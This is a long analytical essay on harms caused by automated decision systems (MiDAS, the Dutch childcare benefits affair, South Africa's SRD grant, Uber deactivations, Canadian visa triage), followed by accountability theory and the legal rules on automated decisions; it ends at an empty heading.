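Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. A federal appeals court wrote in 2019 that MiDAS sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period.

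When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

Fraud requires intent, and neither a discrepancy nor silence shows intent. The penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment, so a person with a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state collected these debts from people's wages and tax refunds.

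The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015:

- Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% were wrong.
- Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of these were wrong.

Fully automated findings of fraud were wrong for about 34,000 people or cases, and roughly 10,000 more wrong findings involved staff. The error rate was 44% when staff were involved and 85% when they were not, which suggests that they helped, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and they may have had easier ones. Even 44% would be an unacceptable error rate for accusations of fraud.

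The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after almost two years. Claimants were suing it in federal court at the time, and it settled that case in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials got no explanation of why a file had scored highly, so they had to examine it without knowing what the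 problem might be.

The model affected which parents officials examined, but most of the financial damage came from how much the tax authority then reclaimed. If a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €11,000, and the parent paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate calculation would reduce the allowance by about €183. The tax authority would reclaim all €11,000, 60 times as much.

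It also labelled many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, which kept them from getting an ordinary repayment plan. In some investigations it stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency. People made these decisions, so the affair was not caused by an algorithm alone.

The harm began in the mid-2000s and lasted well over a decade. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's conduct in 2017, but the highest administrative court continued to accept the recovery of a whole year's benefit until October 2019. A parliamentary committee then described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents.

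### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa created this grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It now pays R370 a month. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checked their applications automatically. The software looked for the applicant's name in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checked with banks how much money had gone into the applicant's account that month. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check decided the result.

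The High Court in Pretoria ruled that the system was unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The system's rules treated any deposit as income, and anyone with deposits above R624 in a month lost the grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that these deposits could be loans or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The organisations that brought the case also complained that the check counted money twice when it moved within a household. For example, if a woman earns R400 and her husband sends her R300 of the R600 he earns, her account shows deposits of R700 and she loses the grant, even though the couple have only R500 each.

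The databases were unreliable too. Both sides accepted that the government did not update them regularly, so people still appeared in them after their circumstances had changed. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which Twala called absurd.

An appeal could do little to correct such mistakes. The regulations barred people from submitting evidence they had not provided when they applied, and the online form accepted only the information it asked for. Someone who needed to show that a deposit was a loan therefore could not do so. During the case, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

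The number of people the system wrongly refused is hard to establish. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Twala attributes this to the stricter criteria, which included a lower income limit and the online requirement. But the share of applications approved was about 69% in both months, so nearly all of the fall in approvals came from people who did not apply, and checking a random sample of the agency's decisions would not have found them.

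The organisations cited a 2021 research report, from before the 2022 rules, which estimated that the agency was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in the later appeal the organisations cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of applicants' appeals failed. These are one side's figures, not findings of the court. Even if the 99% figure is right, it is little evidence of how accurate the original decisions were, because an appeal that excludes new evidence will usually produce the same answer.

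The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of what people had to live on. It said that ignoring loans and gifts could add R60 billion a year to the cost, and that the government could correct mistakes by widening the appeal. Judge Twala agreed that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, but held that the government may not save money by keeping out people who qualify. He noted that SASSA itself had described the bank check as a "blunt instrument" in its reports.

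The court struck down both automated checks and limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person and new evidence on appeal. Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants were not getting their money each month, and the court gave the government four months to produce a plan for paying them. The government had asked for about two years.

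Little of this has happened yet. Damons (2025) reports in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* that the High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the original order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury warned of costs of up to R139 billion a year, and that a judge questioned whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online.

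Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant. The government has extended it to March 2028 and put off a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Uber's deactivation of drivers

The Uber case began when 171 drivers in France went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It complained on their behalf to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch Data Protection Authority handled the case under EU privacy law. It investigated Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

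Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It flagged possible fraud when, for example, drivers took unnecessary detours to increase the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Dutch authority found that the software temporarily deactivated the accounts of flagged drivers and of drivers with low ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

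CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second largest so far under the EU's privacy law.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

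That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out every driver the software suspended for suspected fraud. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the Dutch authority has not published a total either. The 171 drivers are the ones who complained, and nobody outside Uber seems to know how many others there were.

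The size of the fine does not help, because European regulators base fines on turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, and the maximum fine is 4% of that, or €1.78 billion. The authority imposed about 1.85%. The drivers' complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

Uber has stopped the conduct and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026. No court has yet given a final decision. The fine goes to the state, so the drivers get none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

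The published findings also do not include the number of deactivations that were mistakes. Some of the drivers may have committed fraud. The regulator objected because nobody checked before the drivers lost their income.

### What could have exposed the errors

Each system depended on a claim that someone could have checked before the system affected people. The table's information on Uber comes from the regulator's findings, which the company disputes.

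| Case | False claim | What could have exposed it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Average income shows what a person earned in each fortnight | A solver search for an honest claimant with a debt, or independent legal review |
| MiDAS | A discrepancy and no reply show fraud | Full investigation of a few randomly chosen fraud findings |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Foreign nationality indicates risk, and a small shortfall cancels a year's entitlement | An audit that changes only nationality, and a search for small errors with large consequences |
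| South African grant | Every deposit is income, and the databases are up to date | Investigation of a sample of refusals, and a survey of eligible people who did not apply |
| Uber | Software can safely end a driver's income before anyone looks at the case | An audit of the logs to see whether a person acted before each account closed |

MiDAS's failure would have been the easiest to detect. If 85% of its automated findings were wrong, the chance that three randomly chosen findings were all correct was 0.15³, or about 0.3%. A competent investigator could have shown in a few days, without seeing its code, that the system was not working.

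For Robodebt, a solver would need both the statute's fortnightly rule and the averaging formula. It could then search for someone who had reported all their earnings correctly and was still assigned a debt, and it would quickly find the worker who lost their job.

Legal review would have worked less well for the Dutch rule on whole-year recovery. The courts accepted that rule until 2019, so a cautious lawyer in 2015 would probably have told the tax authority that it was acting lawfully. A search for disproportionate results could have shown officials that a €200 shortfall led to an €11,000 debt, but they would still have had to decide that this was wrong.

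The Uber dispute is partly about whether people reviewed every permanent deactivation, as the company says, or software made some of those decisions alone, as the regulator says. A log of who opened each file, when, and what they changed would do much to settle this, though it would not show whether the reviewers did the job well.

The results of a check also have to reach someone who will act on them. Before Robodebt began, Australian officials had legal advice that income averaging was probably unlawful, and SASSA had criticised its own bank check. More testing might not have helped, because these organisations might have ignored those results too.

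### Faulty models, unlawful rules, bad data and silence

A better prediction model would have made little difference in most of these cases. The Dutch tax authority did use a trained model, which was faulty because it used nationality. Robodebt and the South African grant depended on fixed rules, and MiDAS's fraud findings came largely from rules about discrepancies and missed deadlines. Uber's published case contains too little detail about how its software detected fraud to judge the software's accuracy.

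Robodebt's main fault was an unlawful rule. The software divided annual income correctly, and the tax records could be accurate to the dollar, but the law required the agency to use what the person had earned in each fortnight. South Africa had a similar problem with deposits, if the appeal court upholds Twala's reading of "income". Its data was also bad. Even with the right definition of income, the South African agency would have refused people because an old database entry suggested that they had a job or a student grant. Updating the databases would not have stopped the bank check from counting loans as income.

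The reversed burden of proof made all these faults more harmful. Recipients in Australia had to disprove a debt, and claimants in Michigan had ten days to answer an accusation. Dutch parents had to document every payment. In South Africa, applicants had to overcome a deposit or database entry without being able to submit new evidence, and Uber's drivers could dispute a suspension only after they had lost access to work.

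Suppose the benefits agency with the fraud model writes to all 6,500 people it has flagged, and treats anyone who fails to prove their innocence as guilty. Suppose also that 60% of the 4,900 of them it had paid correctly find the right documents and reply in time. The other 1,960 end up with a debt. They may have moved, been ill or lost their payslips, and the agency has learned nothing about whether they were overpaid.

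This also spoils the agency's records. The agency will count those 1,960 cases as confirmed overpayments, so its measured error rate will be much lower than the true one. If it trains its next model on the results, the model will learn to flag people who resemble those who didn't reply. An agency can avoid this by recording silence as "unresolved" and investigating a sample of the unresolved cases itself.

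### The limits of case reports

Inquiries usually begin because something went badly wrong, so these five cases cannot show how often automated decision systems fail. The same handful of public scandals could occur whether other agencies run similar software without serious problems or many of them make the same mistakes unnoticed. The South African and Uber cases also depended on organisations with the money and patience to pursue a complaint for years, and many affected people have no such help.

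The numbers of people harmed are not comparable either, so they cannot meaningfully be added together or used to rank the systems. Australia's figure of 433,000 counts people with unlawful debts, whether or not they had been overpaid. Michigan's figures count fraud findings that the agency later judged wrong, and the Dutch figure counts parents whom the state recognised after they applied. For Uber, the only figures are the number of complainants and the company's own count for one year.

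Case reports also seldom compare the software with the officials it replaced. Australian officials had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, but on a far smaller scale. Dutch officials and judges applied the whole-year rule themselves. Michigan's review is unusual in giving error rates for findings with and without staff involvement, but it covers only one agency, and the two sets of cases may have differed. The reports are good evidence that these systems harmed people and that somebody could have found out sooner. To learn whether caseworkers would do better, an agency would have to give the same random sample of cases to both the software and the caseworkers, and fully investigate each case.

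## Whether anyone is responsible for an unreviewed decision

Someone who loses a benefit or a job because of software usually wants a person to explain the decision and correct it if it was wrong. Whether anyone has to do so is a question of accountability, which Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many ombudsmen cannot formally punish, but they count as forums because their criticism can lead an agency to make amends. An accountability gap exists when a person suffers harm and nobody has to explain it, repair it or bear the consequences.

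Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, normally someone whose faulty conduct helped cause the harm. Legal liability concerns who must pay or accept a penalty, and the law can make a company pay without finding anyone at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer for the harm. For example, an insurer might compensate a family without anyone explaining what went wrong.

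Transparency is not enough for accountability. Publishing source code gives an oversight body evidence to examine, but an agency is not accountable to anyone until a particular body can question it about the code.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

The best-known argument that learning machines create such gaps is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Someone who uses a candle properly and burns their house down is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning fits neither case. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that they miss an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and neither the manufacturer nor the building's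 owner could have predicted the delay.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. When a learning machine produces a harmful output, nobody had both that knowledge and that control.
3. So nobody is responsible for the output.

Suppose a contractor trains a model to recognise households that are no longer entitled to a benefit. One input is the number of changes to a household's file in the past 30 days, because in past cases households with frequent changes often had undeclared jobs. A clerk notices that the agency has misspelled a family's surname and corrects it in nine linked records. The software counts nine changes, the family's score passes the cut-off, and the payment stops that night without anyone reviewing the decision. Nobody had thought about spelling corrections,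 but the contractor had told the agency that about 4% of the model's stops would be wrong. The agency expected 5,000 stops a year, so it expected about 200 wrong ones.

### What the agency knew and could control

The first premise is too strong. A driver who doesn't watch the road may not know that a child is crossing, but that is no excuse. People can be responsible for what they should have known, and what they should have known depends on how hard it was to find out. If spelling corrections caused one stop in every 100, investigators who checked 300 random stops in a trial would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they caused one in 10,000, the investigators would have needed to check about 30,000 stops, or six years' worth, for the same chance. The agency was careless if it missed the common fault, but probably not if it missed the rare one.

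The second premise depends on what the agency had to know. Nobody knew that this family would lose its money, but the manager who approved the system knew that about 200 families a year would. Matthias replies to this kind of point that a statistic about a machine's performance doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. That is true of a single output, but a factory owner who knows that an unguarded machine injures two workers a year is responsible for leaving it unguarded, even without knowing which workers it will injure.

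The agency also had more control than the premise allows. It could not control every score, but it could decide what happened after a high one. Some of Matthias's examples involve machines that work too fast or too far away for a person to step in, such as a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. A benefits agency can take a few weeks to telephone the family before acting on a score. Matthias also argues that society needs learning machines because simpler programs cannot handle the same tasks. This may be true of exploring planets, but agencies paid benefits for decades using officials and fixed rules.

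Choosing to deploy an unpredictable system is therefore an act that someone controls. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions. On this objection, the manager in the family's case is responsible for letting the software stop payments without review, even if nobody is to blame for the mistake about spelling.

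The conclusion also leaves out organisations. The contractor's analyst knew that the model counted changes, the clerk knew that the corrections were harmless, and the manager knew the error rate. None of them knew all three things, but the agency could have set up a routine for combining what they knew. Bovens notes that courts and auditors often hold the organisation itself to account, which saves them from working out which official did what. But a public agency pays any fine with public money, so the people who made the decision may not feel it.

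A duty to answer does not require fault. A legislature could require the head of the agency to explain every wrongful stop and restore the money, whoever caused it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that people can be accountable because of their position, their money or their ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm. Such a duty would give the family most of what it needs. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that no-fault schemes may do little to prevent harm, since a rich company can simply pay, and it pays nothing for risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody.

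Matthias's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that some harmful outputs are nobody's fault, which leaves open whether someone must still answer for them.

### Which gaps survive

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four. The family's case contains some version of each:

| Gap | What is missing | In the family's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Exists only if reasonable testing would have missed the fault |
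| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in a decision to others | The officer who answers the telephone cannot say why the payment stopped |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a forum | The contractor treats the model as a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who have the means and motivation to do it | Nobody had the job of checking what counted as a change |

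The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, and it may be the easiest to accept. Simpson and Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this comparison, agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they worry that engineers would end up deciding how much risk is reasonable, and so setting the standard for judging their own work. In this case, the contractor would decide whether 200 wrong stops a year was tolerable.

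The other gaps can remain even when someone is clearly to blame. If the manager resigns, the officer on the telephone still cannot explain the decision, and still nobody has the job of checking the inputs. A technique that explains the model's scores would help the officer, but only after the payments had stopped. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want organisations to design systems so that, for each relevant action, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do and knows that they may have to answer for it. An agency could apply a simple version of this test before launch by asking who that person is for each action.

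These gaps can arise without machine learning. Officials knew exactly how Robodebt averaged people's incomes, but the government kept using the method for more than two years after a tribunal member first ruled against it.

### Many hands and the nearest human

The family would also struggle to find out who had caused the error. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, explain that the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the people whose decisions led to it. Separate teams write parts of a program, the program depends on other software, and the hardware may fail too. Machine learning involves still more people, who choose the data, define what the model should predict, and select and monitor the model. If they start from a model that another company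 has trained, many more people will have contributed to the result. Cooper and colleagues think such harms can be traced with enough technical work, which is a reason to keep records of who chose what.

Developers and agencies can also use error rates to avoid blame. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can call every wrong diagnosis an expected error. The agency could say the same about the family's case, because 4% of stops were wrong, as the contractor had promised. It could do so even though the 4% figure also shows that it knew about the harm.

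Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with many hands besides holding the whole organisation to account. It can call the person at the top to account, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can treat every member as equally answerable, which would make the clerk who corrected the spelling as answerable as the manager who approved the system. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which is the fairest method but the hardest for an outsider to use.

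Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles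 Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Similarly, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Elish argues that the operators took more of the blame than their control over the plant justified, without denying that they made serious mistakes. A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, but the conditions are easy to reproduce in an office. Suppose the agency responds to the family's complaint by having an officer approve each stop in three minutes, without seeing which inputs raised the score. The next wrongful stop will be recorded as that officer's decision.

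When no officer reviews the case, the claimant may be the one who is blamed for an error. In the South African grant case, the government argued that applicants should keep their own database entries up to date. The agency could likewise tell the family that they should have reported the misspelling sooner.

### Canada's visa triage, from the applicant's side

Research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses a system. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that researchers should also examine whether the affected person can understand and question the decision. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this from Canada, where the immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity.

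The system can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules, but an officer still screens the application for other problems. Officers make every refusal, and they do not see the software's rules or analysis. The sorting can still affect people whose applications it does not treat as routine, because they benefit less from the faster processing.

The department disclosed more than many agencies do. It published a review by Canada's National Research Council and an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. These documents show that the model is a decision tree. The reviewers praised its transparency and suggested trying more complex models. The department replied that it preferred one it could explain. This exchange had some features of accountability, since a specific body examined the system and the department gave reasons for its choice.

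Applicants learned much less. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The assessment mentions bias tests and logs of overridden decisions, but the department has not published many of these records. The assessment also gives little detail about which facts the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects what happens next.

Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, about 5% of which dealt specifically with visitor visas. In one post, a user described a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover and reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter said the friend's finances were insufficient, and the user asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users tried to work out the criteria by comparing cases, and advised applicants to show that they owned property or had a job to return to.

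Das and colleagues identify three mismatches between the documents and these accounts:

- **Knowledge.** The department and its reviewers could examine the model's logic, while applicants had to guess at the criteria from other people's results.
- **Location.** The documents describe uniform procedures and discuss bias testing by gender, but say little about nationality. Applicants wondered whether their passport or an existing US visa would affect the outcome.
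- **Time.** The assessment rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Applicants wrote about job offers that would not wait, and one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before the birth.

The posts cannot show that the software caused any particular refusal or delay, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. Some of what puzzled them came from officers' decisions and brief refusal letters, so publishing more about the model would not have been enough. The traveller with C$1,500 could have read the entire decision tree without learning why an officer thought the money was too little. He needed to know how much money a four-hour stop required, and to have a chance to dispute it with someone who could change the result.

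## What the law requires when a machine decides

The traveller with C$1,500 needed a reason for the refusal and a chance to dispute it. Whether someone in that position has a right to either depends on the country, whether a public body or a company made the decision, and often how much of the deciding a person did rather than a machine.

### Was a person meaningfully involved?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions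 must contain its own safeguards.

Much therefore depends on the word "solely". The EU's data protection regulators say in their guidance that a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

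An organisation might also avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

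The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a decision must draw on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. In the fraud example, officers who reverse 30% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones uphold about 75% of all flags. It is unclear whether that rate would make the flag a decision.

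Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first draft compromise appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. Until the two agree on a text, the current Article 22 remains in force.

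Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone if they offer safeguards afterwards. Strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and a minister can set out in regulations which kinds of case meet that test.

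California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, contain a more detailed test. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, they cover software that a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. (A separate California law, SB 947, deals with automated systems in the discipline and dismissal of workers and applies from 1 July 2027.)

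Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies even when a person makes the final decision. The system's output only has to be more than a minimal factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law is also due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What it covers | Does meaningful human involvement take a decision outside it? |
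|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Yes |
| California's privacy regulations | Software that replaces a human decision-maker | Yes |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences a decision | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring | No |

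However, Colorado's law has other exclusions. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review, so it would probably not cover a tool like the one the Home Office uses to summarise asylum interviews. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, which might exempt the benefits agency's fraud model altogether.

Under the other American and European rules that depend on human involvement, the agency's easiest way to avoid the rules is to have an officer sign each decision. A signature alone should fail all three tests, but the tests concern the reviewer's position and conduct, not their results. Suppose the agency trains its officers, gives them the file and lets them overrule the model, and they look at each case but still uphold 70% of the wrong flags. A court might well find that they were meaningfully involved, and the 3,430 people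 they wrongly accused would then lose the protections for solely automated decisions. None of these rules requires the agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### What must an organisation show before using the software?

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules of this kind. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs, manages workers or scores people's credit among high-risk uses. The act's list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data, document and log how the system works, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, taking automation bias into account. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and public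 bodies must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights before they use it.

These duties apply whether or not a person signs the decision, but only if the software counts as AI. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside the act, although Article 22 of the GDPR could have applied to a similar scheme in the EU.

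The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the member states gave final approval in late June, about five weeks before the original deadline.

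The act has banned a few uses since February 2025. One is predicting whether someone will commit a crime, but only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that supports a person's assessment of facts about an actual crime remains legal.

Colorado passed a law with similar aims in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by a privacy group that opposed the change, lists what the new law drops:

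- the duty of developers and deployers to take care to avoid discrimination
- risk management programmes
- impact assessments
- reports to the state's attorney general.

The remaining requirements are mostly about documentation. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limits are and how to review its output. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. If the law covered a fraud model that its developer knew was wrong about three quarters of the people it flags, the developer would have to disclose that limitation, but SB 26-189 would not prevent the deployer from using the model.

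Public bodies sometimes have older duties that go further. South Wales Police used facial recognition software whose manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its duty under equality law to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a US federal court held that Idaho's formula for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities violated their constitutional rights, partly because the data behind it were unreliable.

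### What must an official find out before deciding?

English public law has long required officials to inquire before they decide. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty applies however the decision is made. A caseworker who reads only a machine's summary of an interview may breach it if the summary left out something important.

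The duty to inquire is limited, because courts generally let the official decide how much inquiry is enough and step in only if no reasonable official could have been satisfied with it. A claimant would probably have trouble proving that ten minutes on a file was too little, but an agency that stopped payments because of a score, without any inquiry, would have a harder time defending its decision.

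Courts can also reject an automated rule itself. Britain's Universal Credit software counted wages by the date they arrived, so an early payday before a weekend or bank holiday could put two salaries in the same month. The software had followed the regulations, but in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the government not to fix the problem.

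The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, and benefits that a person already receives count as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The agency must tell them its reasons, let them answer the evidence, and have someone impartial make the decision. An agency that used software to stop these payments without a prior hearing would not meet that standard, even if it offered an appeal later.

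But *Goldberg* does not cover every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments after a review on paper, with a hearing afterwards. It told judges to weigh three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
3. what the safeguard would cost the government.

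Statistical evidence could matter most for the second factor. About three quarters of the benefits agency's 6,500 flags concern people it had paid correctly, which is a strong argument for holding a hearing on each flag. If only 1% of the flags were wrong, the agency could more easily defend a review on paper. But a claimant needs the error rate to argue for a hearing, and the agency may never have measured it.

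Due process gives less protection against a score that a judge uses as advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that his sentencing judge had seen a COMPAS score whose calculation was a trade secret. The state's supreme court allowed the score because he could check the facts that went into it and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must receive written warnings about its weaknesses. These warnings may not change much, since judges still see the score.

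These constitutional rules, including due process, bind only the government, so people applying to private employers or lenders in the United States depend on statutes such as Colorado's.

### What can the affected person learn and contest?

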